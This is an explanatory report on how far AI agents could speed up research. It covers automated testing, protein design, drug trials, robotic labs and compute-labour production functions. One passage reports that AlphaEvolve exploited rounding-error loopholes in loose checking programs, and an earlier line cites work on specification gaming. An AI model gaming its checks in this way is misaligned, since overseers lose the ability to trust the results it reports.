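In the NanoGPT speedrun, Muon, an optimiser invented by people, cut training time by 21%. Two AI-assisted changes, a faster library call and a merged GPU operation, saved about 1% each. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because Muon came early, when the training recipe had far more room for improvement.

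Newer models can find harder improvements. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not add any new ideas to the leading solution, so they improved an older one instead, mostly by shortening its training schedule. Fable 5 improved on the leading solution.

### When the crossing point disappears

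The curves cross only if an agent's returns diminish faster than people's. If agents could find every kind of improvement that people can, at no greater cost, people would never catch up and there would no longer be a horizon. METR suggests that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research and development.

Agents may already be more cost-effective than people on some narrow tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against total spending for four TasteVal tasks and found that Opus 5.5 scored higher than the experts at lower cost across the budgets they observed. The experts might have overtaken the model with more time, but there was no clear sign of this in their scores.

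The horizon also leaves out people who work with agents, as many researchers now do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every participant had an AI model, so the figure measures only the advantage of the newer model over the older one.

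For open-ended work, even drawing the curves is harder, because no program can score the progress made with each dollar. The persona agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received an extra day and spent nine hours of it testing a new method on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent wrote up the negative result.

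## From many designs to tested products

An improved program, web page or drug found in a search still has to work for the people who use it, and testing whether it does often takes more than processor time. Compute can generate *variants*, meaning alternative designs of the same product, much faster than most organisations can test them.

### The product funnel

Product development narrows like a funnel. A team generates many designs, tests some of them and drops the failures at each later stage. If it tests T designs, the expected number of finished products is

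products = T × h × s₁ × s₂ × …

where h is the share of tested designs that pass the first test, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares that pass each later stage. The number of designs generated does not appear in the formula. When testing capacity is fixed, generating more designs helps only if it lets the team pick better ones to test, which raises h or one of the later shares.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 designs a month, and 1% of all designs would pass. A computer program scores every design, and the laboratory tests the 100 with the highest scores. The table gives the expected number that pass, assuming scores and true quality are jointly normally distributed. A correlation of 0 between them means the score is worthless, and 1 would mean it ranks the designs perfectly.

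| Designs generated | Passes, correlation 0 | Passes, correlation 0.5 | Passes, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 13 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 23 | 72 |

If the score has no predictive value, generating more designs doesn't increase the number that pass. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 10,000 designs to 100,000 raises the number of passes from 13 to 23. Improving the correlation to 0.8 raises it from 13 to 38 with the same 10,000 designs, so longer simulations of existing designs may be a better use of spare compute than generating new ones. The figures for the largest searches are probably too high, because extreme scores are the most likely to result from an error in the scoring program.

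Later stages can cancel the gain. If a tenth of the designs that pass are safe, and a fifth of the safe ones are useful enough to sell, 13 passing designs a month yield 0.26 products and 38 yield 0.76. But if the safety laboratory can take only ten designs a month, either number yields 0.2 products, and the remaining designs wait in a queue. The passing designs may also be near-copies of one design, in which case they could all fail for the same reason.

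Choosing candidates well takes money and time. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every model call and simulation uses both, so an agent has to decide which candidates should get more computation before any of them reaches a laboratory. It recommends weighing a candidate's plausibility, the cost of the test, and how much uncertainty the result would remove.

### Software with automatic tests

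More designs become tested products when a computer can run the tests. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. Google was already using some of AlphaEvolve's results when Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025.

| Product | How the search tested it | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulation of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
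| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | Timing on the chips themselves | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| GPU code for attention, a core operation of language models | Timing and checks of the output | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit for an AI chip | Checks that the circuit still gave correct answers | Removed unnecessary bits, for use in a future chip |

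The second row shows that a large improvement to one component can produce only a small improvement in the whole. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of training time, the code had accounted for only about 5% of it. The job-assignment rule also improved its own task only slightly, but Google runs it across all its data centres.

Even here, people made the final decision, since an automatic test measures only what it was programmed to measure. Google's engineers valued the job-assignment rule partly because it was short, readable code that they could debug, and hardware designers had to verify the circuit.

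In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported results from using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems. The system matched the best known result in most of them and improved on it in several. It also exploited loopholes, such as rounding errors, when the checking program was too loose, so the mathematicians had to write stricter checks.

### How user traffic limits online tests

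Making a program faster doesn't necessarily make people like it more. To learn whether a change to a website helps, companies run A/B tests. Software randomly shows each visitor either the current version or a new one, then compares an outcome such as the share who buy something. These tests run automatically, but each one uses up some of the site's visitors.

The usual rule for the number of users needed in each group is

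n = 16 × σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the outcome between users and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the cut-off for statistical significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. Suppose 5% of visitors buy something, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5.25%:

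1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
2. The effect is 0.0025, and its square is 0.00000625.
3. Each version needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.00000625 = 121,600 users, or about 122,000.

A site with a million visitors a week could therefore test seven new versions against the current one each week. If an agent wrote 1,000 versions in an afternoon, testing them all would take more than two years. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many users.

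Testing more versions also produces more false winners. If none of the 1,000 had any effect, about 25 would still appear significantly better than the current version. A cut-off strict enough to make even one false result unlikely would need about three times as many users per version.

Large companies run more tests on the same traffic by entering each visitor in many tests at once, which works when the changes affect different parts of a site and do not interact. But a visitor can see only one version of a given button, so 1,000 designs for the same button still have to split the traffic. Companies can also reduce the variance in their results. Microsoft researchers showed in 2013 that using each person's behaviour before the test to predict their behaviour during it could remove about half the variance, which halves the number of users needed. This doesn't work for first-time visitors,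 who have no history.

Compute can also screen out poor versions before users see them, as in the funnel example. How much this helps depends on how well the screening score predicts what users do, and people are not very good at predicting that. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve.

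### Proteins that bind to their targets

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes proteins that general-purpose models designed using reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets.

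The hits were unevenly spread across the five targets. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. More designs for IL-17A would add to the 18 binders already found, while a team working on the last target has only one candidate to take further.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% hit rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is not controlled, since hit rates depend heavily on the targets and on how strong the binding must be to count. On a benchmark of designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs from a newer internal OpenAI model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But a computer judged those designs, and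 nobody has yet made them.

OpenAI's success rates were much higher when the models altered proteins that already worked. Of 182 redesigned versions of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 (70%) bound to their target. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still bound. Most of these 307 successful variants do the same job as the protein they came from, so they do not amount to 307 new medicines. A variant can still be valuable if it is more stable or easier to manufacture than the original.

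Laboratories are also getting larger. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. AI will design proteins, and automated equipment will make and test them. The plan is to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 205 a day. At that rate, a set as large as OpenAI's 322 designs would take less than two days, though a laboratory of this kind adds capacity only for the first part of the process that turns designs into tested products.

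### From a binding protein to an approved medicine

A laboratory binding test shows that a protein attaches to its target. As oaoage notes, later tests must show that it does not interact with other proteins, stays intact, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Developers also have to check whether they can manufacture it reliably and whether it reaches the right tissue in an animal. Only then can they ask a regulator for permission to begin clinical trials, which are tests in people.

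The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, calculated how often drug programmes moved from each clinical stage to the next between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Is there evidence that it helps patients? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | 58% |
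| Regulatory review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 7.9%, so about one programme in 13 that enters phase 1 ends in an approved medicine. Going from phase 1 to approval took about ten and a half years on average. If better drug selection raised the phase 2 share from 29% to 40%, the overall rate would rise to 10.9%. That would yield as many medicines as putting 38% more candidates into phase 1, and far fewer people would take drugs that fail.

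More drugs that originated with AI have entered clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 75 molecules from AI-focused companies that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, four succeeded. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the study doesn't show that AI has made drugs more likely to help patients.

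The company Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, and reported encouraging trial results in 2025. In the 12-week trial with 71 patients, the group on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in a measure of lung capacity, while the placebo group lost an average of 20. The trial mainly tested safety, and a larger one has to confirm the benefit.

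Counting drugs with an AI origin also doesn't show that the total number of new drugs has risen. Companies might have spent the same money on clinical trials of other candidates, and many older drugs relied on some computer modelling too. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 59 new drugs in 2018, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. These figures show no rise, but they are weak evidence against AI, because most of those drugs entered clinical trials before modern language models existed. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that AI has not accelerated drug discovery to a degree comparable with mathematics.

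### Teams of agents and robots

Robots can run physical tests without a person at the bench, so an agent can complete the whole research loop. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight identical stations. Each had two robot arms, cameras, one GPU and its own coding agent. The agents tried to improve the program that controlled the arms on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes.

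In the first stage, people helped an agent build the test, mainly by recording a few minutes of successes and failures. The agent used the recordings to write code that recognised success, and it also wrote routines that put the objects back for the next attempt. In the second stage, these routines stayed unchanged and the agents worked alone. They read papers, changed the training code, ran the arms and studied the results. The eight agents shared code and findings through Git, which tracks versions of software, and could adopt each other's successful changes.

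| Task | One robot and agent | Eight robots and agents | Speed-up | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | About 2.5 times | 5, then 16 |
| Inserting pins | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.3 times | At least 1.5, then about 5.3 |

Using eight times as many robots cut the time by a little more than half. The last column counts each robot for the whole run, and by that count the faster result took roughly three times as much robot time.

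Xiao and colleagues found that robot utilisation, the share of research time a robot spends running experiments, fell as the fleet grew, while GPU use rose. Agents in a team spent more time reading and summarising each other's work and less time operating their own robots. A robot also stood idle while its agent read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. Token use per minute grew in proportion to the fleet up to four agents, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a successful program rose much faster than the time needed fell.

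Most of the team's progress on the pin task came from a few ideas. One change to the training method, which kept the controller close to the demonstrations it had learned from, raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Two later adjustments added 0.9 and 1.3 points. When progress depends on a few good ideas, using eight robots mostly reduces the time it takes to find the next one.

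Confirming success also takes physical time. On the pin task, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row, with a limited number of retries allowed each time. A controller that succeeds 98% of the time would pass such a test only 36% of the time. If one attempt and its reset took 20 seconds, 50 attempts would take nearly 17 minutes, however many GPUs the station had.

Simulation is faster than testing on real robots, but success in it doesn't always carry over. All three coding agents that the researchers compared solved the block-pushing task in a simulator, and two of them reached 95% success in about two hours. Two of the three failed at the same task with real robots, because friction and the arms' behaviour varied between attempts. Written lessons carried over better. The agents' summary of what they had learned from the pin task helped new agents learn to insert GPUs into a motherboard.

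### What slows robotic laboratories

Biology experiments also need time for living things to grow. In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a laboratory that runs a closed loop of research on brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) explains in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers gave the system information about the yeast's genes, its metabolism and earlier studies. The system combines language models with automated reasoning and laboratory robots. It picks questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its hypotheses.

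The project builds on Eve, a robot that Ross King's group designed for early drug discovery. *Genesis* (2024) notes that Eve's method of choosing which compounds to test did better than standard screening in an economic model. As in the funnel example, the gain came from choosing tests well. Experiments with Eve also showed that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites.

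King expects autonomous laboratories to explore biology much faster than people can today, but the Chalmers announcement includes no measured speed-up. People still set the priorities, interpret the wider significance and handle ethical oversight. Growing and measuring the yeast also limits the speed, because extra processors can't shorten that time, as with other serial time. Suppose this work takes three days, and an agent cuts the planning and analysis from two days to one hour. The cycle shrinks from five days to just over three, so the laboratory works about 1.6 times as fast.

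Gains can be much larger in materials research, where experiments are faster because there are no cells to grow. According to Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, the A-Lab in Berkeley, the automated materials laboratory whose early results needed reanalysis, now runs cycles of experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan them with X-rays, and each result informs the next experiment.

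Small faults can stop all of this. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the robots can't always recover, and the system alerts a sleeping graduate student. The student can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely, but if a fault at one in the morning waits until nine, the lab loses a third of a day's work. Some equipment is also hard for robots to operate. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

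Robots also can't yet do many kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation is mostly limited to some chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials create safety problems that software doesn't. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that a biomedical test often gives only part of the answer. A drug that fails in mice may have missed its target, reached it at too low a dose, or hit a target that doesn't matter for the disease. The agent then has to run another slow test to find out which.

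### A growing backlog of untested hypotheses

Google DeepMind has argued that validation is becoming a bottleneck, and a survey by the company and its partners offers some evidence. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The researchers recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and the answers are the scientists' own impressions.

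A backlog can grow even as a group tests more ideas. DeepTech深科技 gives the hypothetical example of a group that used to produce ten good ideas a month and test eight. With AI it produces 100 and tests ten. The backlog now grows by 90 a month instead of two, but the group tests 25% more ideas than before. Discoveries could rise by more than 25% if the group chose its ten tests well, or by less if most of the new ideas were poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

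Scientists appear to save time with AI. About three-quarters of those sampled reported a net saving, which averaged just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the rest saved nothing, the average across the whole sample would be closer to five hours. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

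Much of the help AI gives scientists is with desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Finishing these tasks sooner doesn't free up laboratory instruments. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, almost a quarter of scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint.

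The shortage of tests may also affect which questions scientists ask. About half of those surveyed said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most said it had made research in their field more ambitious. Codreanu suggested to Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh an easy test with a modest result against an expensive one that will probably fail but could matter far more.

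## How compute and research labour combine

AI research needs compute to run experiments and labour to choose, code and interpret them, but it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol. AI agents could make that labour very plentiful. How well labour can replace compute determines how much faster research would then go on the same processors, and how much an extra processor would add.

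### Two production functions

A *production function* is a formula that gives output from the amounts of its inputs. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple one for AI research in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

All three quantities are multiples of today's level. Compute means experiment compute, and labour means the speed at which a company's staff work. Doubling labour lets everyone do in one hour what used to take two, which Greenblatt considers much more useful than doubling the number of staff.

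Ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the progress. Ten times the compute gives 2.8 times, and ten times both gives ten times. Greenblatt also worked through the case of staff who become four times as fast:

1. Software progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15.
2. Software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.
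3. Overall progress is therefore about 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast.

Staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The exponents are guesses, though, and Greenblatt finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. Staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast if the labour exponent is 0.7, and 21 times as fast if it is 0.3.

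In this function, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about 30 times. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity function, allows for a limit:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. ρ sets how well the inputs replace each other. Economists usually convert it to the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), which is Greenblatt's function when a = 0.45.

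Suppose labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed at 1, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4. Then L^ρ is 10^−0.4, or 0.398, and K^ρ is still 1, so their average is 0.699. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 2.4. The table gives the results for other values, also with compute fixed.

| Research labour | Progress at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | Progress at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Progress at ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
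|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The three columns would be hard to tell apart in real data with ten times the labour, but they differ greatly with 1,000 times.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so progress approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) × K, which is proportional to compute. Extra compute therefore becomes more valuable as labour becomes plentiful. Starting from today's balance, doubling compute alone raises progress by about 40% in all three columns. With 1,000 times the labour, the same doubling adds 41% at ρ = 0, 73% at ρ = −0.2 and 91% at ρ = −0.4.

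In an automated pipeline, AI agents do the research labour, so labour also requires compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats agent compute and experiment compute as separate inputs, since a shortage of either could hold back progress. In both formulas, doubling every input doubles the pace of progress. An operator who doubled all R&D compute and kept the same split between agents and experiments would therefore double the pace, provided that twice the agent compute yielded twice the useful labour. It usually yields less, because extra agents duplicate each other's work.

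### What four companies bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages. Compute and research labour look like substitutes if companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on compute, and like complements if that share fell.

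Counting compute in ordinary units, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour easily replaces compute. When they instead counted *near-frontier experiments*, which are run at a scale close to that of the largest current models, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is within one standard error of the estimate. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with it.

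The same accounts can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical company's staff and wages stay the same, and a near-frontier experiment takes 1% of the compute of its largest training run.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of compute | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Research compute, in units | 300 | 3,000 |
| Largest training run, in units | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One near-frontier experiment, in units | 10 | 100 |
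| Price of one near-frontier experiment | $10 | $20 |
| Near-frontier experiments the company can run | 30 | 30 |
| Spending on research compute | $300 | $600 |

The estimated elasticity depends on how compute is measured. The price of a unit of compute fell to a fifth of its earlier level, and the company bought ten times as many units. That implies an elasticity of ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, so compute looks like a substitute for labour. But the price of a near-frontier experiment doubled and the company still bought 30, which implies an elasticity of zero. Compute and model size both grew tenfold, so the company could run no more experiments near the scale of its models than before.

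Better software doesn't change the count either. A new method that halves the compute needed for a given result does so for both the experiments and the largest training run, so their ratio stays the same.

The data can't show which way of counting is right, and Whitfill and Wu don't outright prefer either. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong", and it makes the number of near-frontier experiments in their data constant by assumption. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

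The estimate in ordinary units is less stable than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, and changing how the price of compute was calculated lowered it to 0.89. At 0.89, compute and labour are weak complements. With equal weights, the ceiling is then about 325 times today's pace, so a value below 1 can still leave room for a large speed-up. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all the main checks.

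### Estimates from factories

Epoch AI's 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that limited compute would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. With no good estimate available for AI research, the essay uses one from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of five or six times today's pace.

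Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note labelled as rough. Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value nearer zero in AI research.

In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of only about two, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine a company whose staff were all as good as its median employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if the staff were all as good as its best employee instead.

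Studies that follow firms for longer tend to find higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A factory may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

A research company could also make progress by designing better experiments, stopping failing ones early, generating better training data, or improving the prompts and tools around an existing model. A limit on one of these methods doesn't matter much if another still works. The time saved by better planning in Pakhomov and colleagues' optimiser test and the gains from longer thinking in TasteVal support part of this argument.

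However, these savings run out once a plan has no wasted runs left for more thought to remove. Davidson accepts that experiments will eventually limit progress and disagrees mainly about when.

Davidson's most likely range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, rests mostly on a judgement about how high the ceiling is. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of AI researchers, far cleverer than any person, would speed up software progress by less than ten times if they joined a company tomorrow and had to use its existing processors. Davidson also finds a speed-up of less than 30 times somewhat implausible. These judgements rule out most of the factory estimates, but Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

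Within Davidson's range, compute makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. At that point, the pace could be 20 times today's if ρ = −0.2, compared with 316 times if ρ = 0. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could, in under a year, match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. That forecast also depends on how strongly better software increases the supply of AI labour.

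### Growth rates and earlier automation

Epoch AI also has evidence from AI itself, where experiment compute and software efficiency were both growing by a factor of three to four a year when the essay came out, faster than in other areas of software. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, points out that software progress also keeps pace with hardware in other fields, and did so before deep learning. Such a close match would be surprising if extra labour could easily substitute for compute.

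The match suggests that compute matters, but it is weak evidence about ρ because research staff grew over the same years, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Greenblatt's function, which has no ceiling, would also link faster compute growth to faster software progress. Epoch AI itself says that the coincidence isn't enough to tell whether the inputs are complements.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model an extreme case in which software progress comes from investment in compute, so labour alone can never set off an acceleration. They use the model to explain why the length of tasks AI can complete has grown steadily alongside compute. Their model predicts steady growth in both, but other models can fit two smooth curves equally well.

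The essay's other evidence is that programming libraries and coding assistants have already taken over much of the work of research, with only modest benefits. But a modest speed-up of the staff should have modest effects under any of these formulas. In Greenblatt's formula, staff who work 1.5 times as fast raise software progress by only 25%. The essay also predates the agents that now write most of the code at leading companies.

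Epoch AI was once less inclined to expect a bottleneck. An earlier analysis, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, treated researchers' effort as the only input and found a runaway acceleration about as likely as not. It warned that this would overstate the chance of acceleration if experiments also mattered and software progress didn't make them much cheaper.

### Compute since AlexNet

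Critics of the early ceiling also cite history. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom, appeared in 2012. By rough estimates, the compute available for AI experiments grew more than ten-million-fold over the next 13 years, while the number of frontier researchers grew perhaps a thousandfold.

Such uneven growth is hard to reconcile with ρ = −0.4. If compute and labour were in balance in 2012, labour would now be so scarce that doubling compute would raise progress by less than 2%, and companies would be unlikely to spend so much on it. If the inputs are in balance now, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have added less than 2%. That also seems wrong, because many ideas from those years proved useful. With ρ = −0.2, the figure is about 10%, which is more plausible.

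Much of this objection goes away if compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it allows. Companies used their extra compute to train larger models, so the number of experiments they could run near the largest scale did not grow ten-million-fold. It may have stayed level or fallen. Measured this way, the gap between the two inputs never grew so large, and the history is compatible with a strong bottleneck. This would also explain why companies kept buying compute as it became cheaper, since they needed more of it just to keep the number of large experiments constant.

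Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. The reply is weaker for a single company than for the world as a whole, because a company that spends 100 times as much on its largest model can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, whatever happens to its rivals. Research labour also grew, and may have made up for part of any shortfall in experiments.

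### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, their progress depends on the total amount of compute, and they can get much more out of it by planning well. But if they have to test ideas near full scale, the number of such tests they can run limits how fast they progress.

Some evidence favours large tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains in language-model training efficiency depend on scale. Efficiency rose by a factor of tens of thousands for frontier developers, but by far less for developers of small models. Because such an improvement can look modest in a small test, a company may not recognise it until it commits a lot of compute. According to the paper, software progress may slow substantially if compute stops growing.

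Much other work on software progress sets this possibility aside. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If that assumption is wrong, the software gains available on a fixed stock of processors may depend on the stock's size.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), researchers at AI companies gave examples of research that needs large models and research that needs little compute. One said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that experimented only on the smaller models might have dropped the method. But the time needed to write code often limits small experiments more than compute does, so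 plentiful AI labour would allow many more of them. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower purpose, also takes little compute.

Researchers can sometimes predict the result of a large experiment by training smaller models of several sizes, plotting the results and extending the curve. This works well for some changes to a model or its training and fails for others. A better prediction method would itself be a valuable discovery, because researchers could run many small experiments with the compute that one near-frontier experiment uses.

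A company could also temporarily limit its models to a tenth of the largest training run it could run. At the rate of software progress that Epoch AI reports, this would set it back roughly two years, but it could run about ten times as many experiments near the smaller scale. If plentiful labour then made research at that scale ten times as fast, the company would recover the loss in less than three months. The plan would fail if the smaller models lacked the abilities the company wants to improve, or if the new methods stopped working at full scale.

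Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat this as unsettled. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They also note that in some cases researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. Davidson is one of the paper's 22 authors.

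### Guesses from inside the companies

The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed, all of whom had worked at leading AI companies, also estimated the overall effect. In March 2024 they imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for processors. They still thought AI progress might become between 2 and 20 times as fast. With equal weights and 900 times the labour, a twofold gain corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold gain to about −0.07. This range covers almost all the disputed values of ρ. The conversion is approximate because the researchers were estimating all AI progress, not only progress in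 software.

The interviewees disagreed most about how much better experiments could become. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that random noise limits further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could bring large gains. The interviewers drew their small sample from their own contacts, whom they describe as more likely than most to expect fast progress.

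### Slow corporations

One way to judge the effect of more research labour is to consider how much slower research would be with less. In a thought experiment, three companies each have the same total compute, 10 million years of processing on one H100 GPU, but very different workforces.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | One week | One year | 50 years |
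| Researchers and engineers | 800, no better than today's median | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

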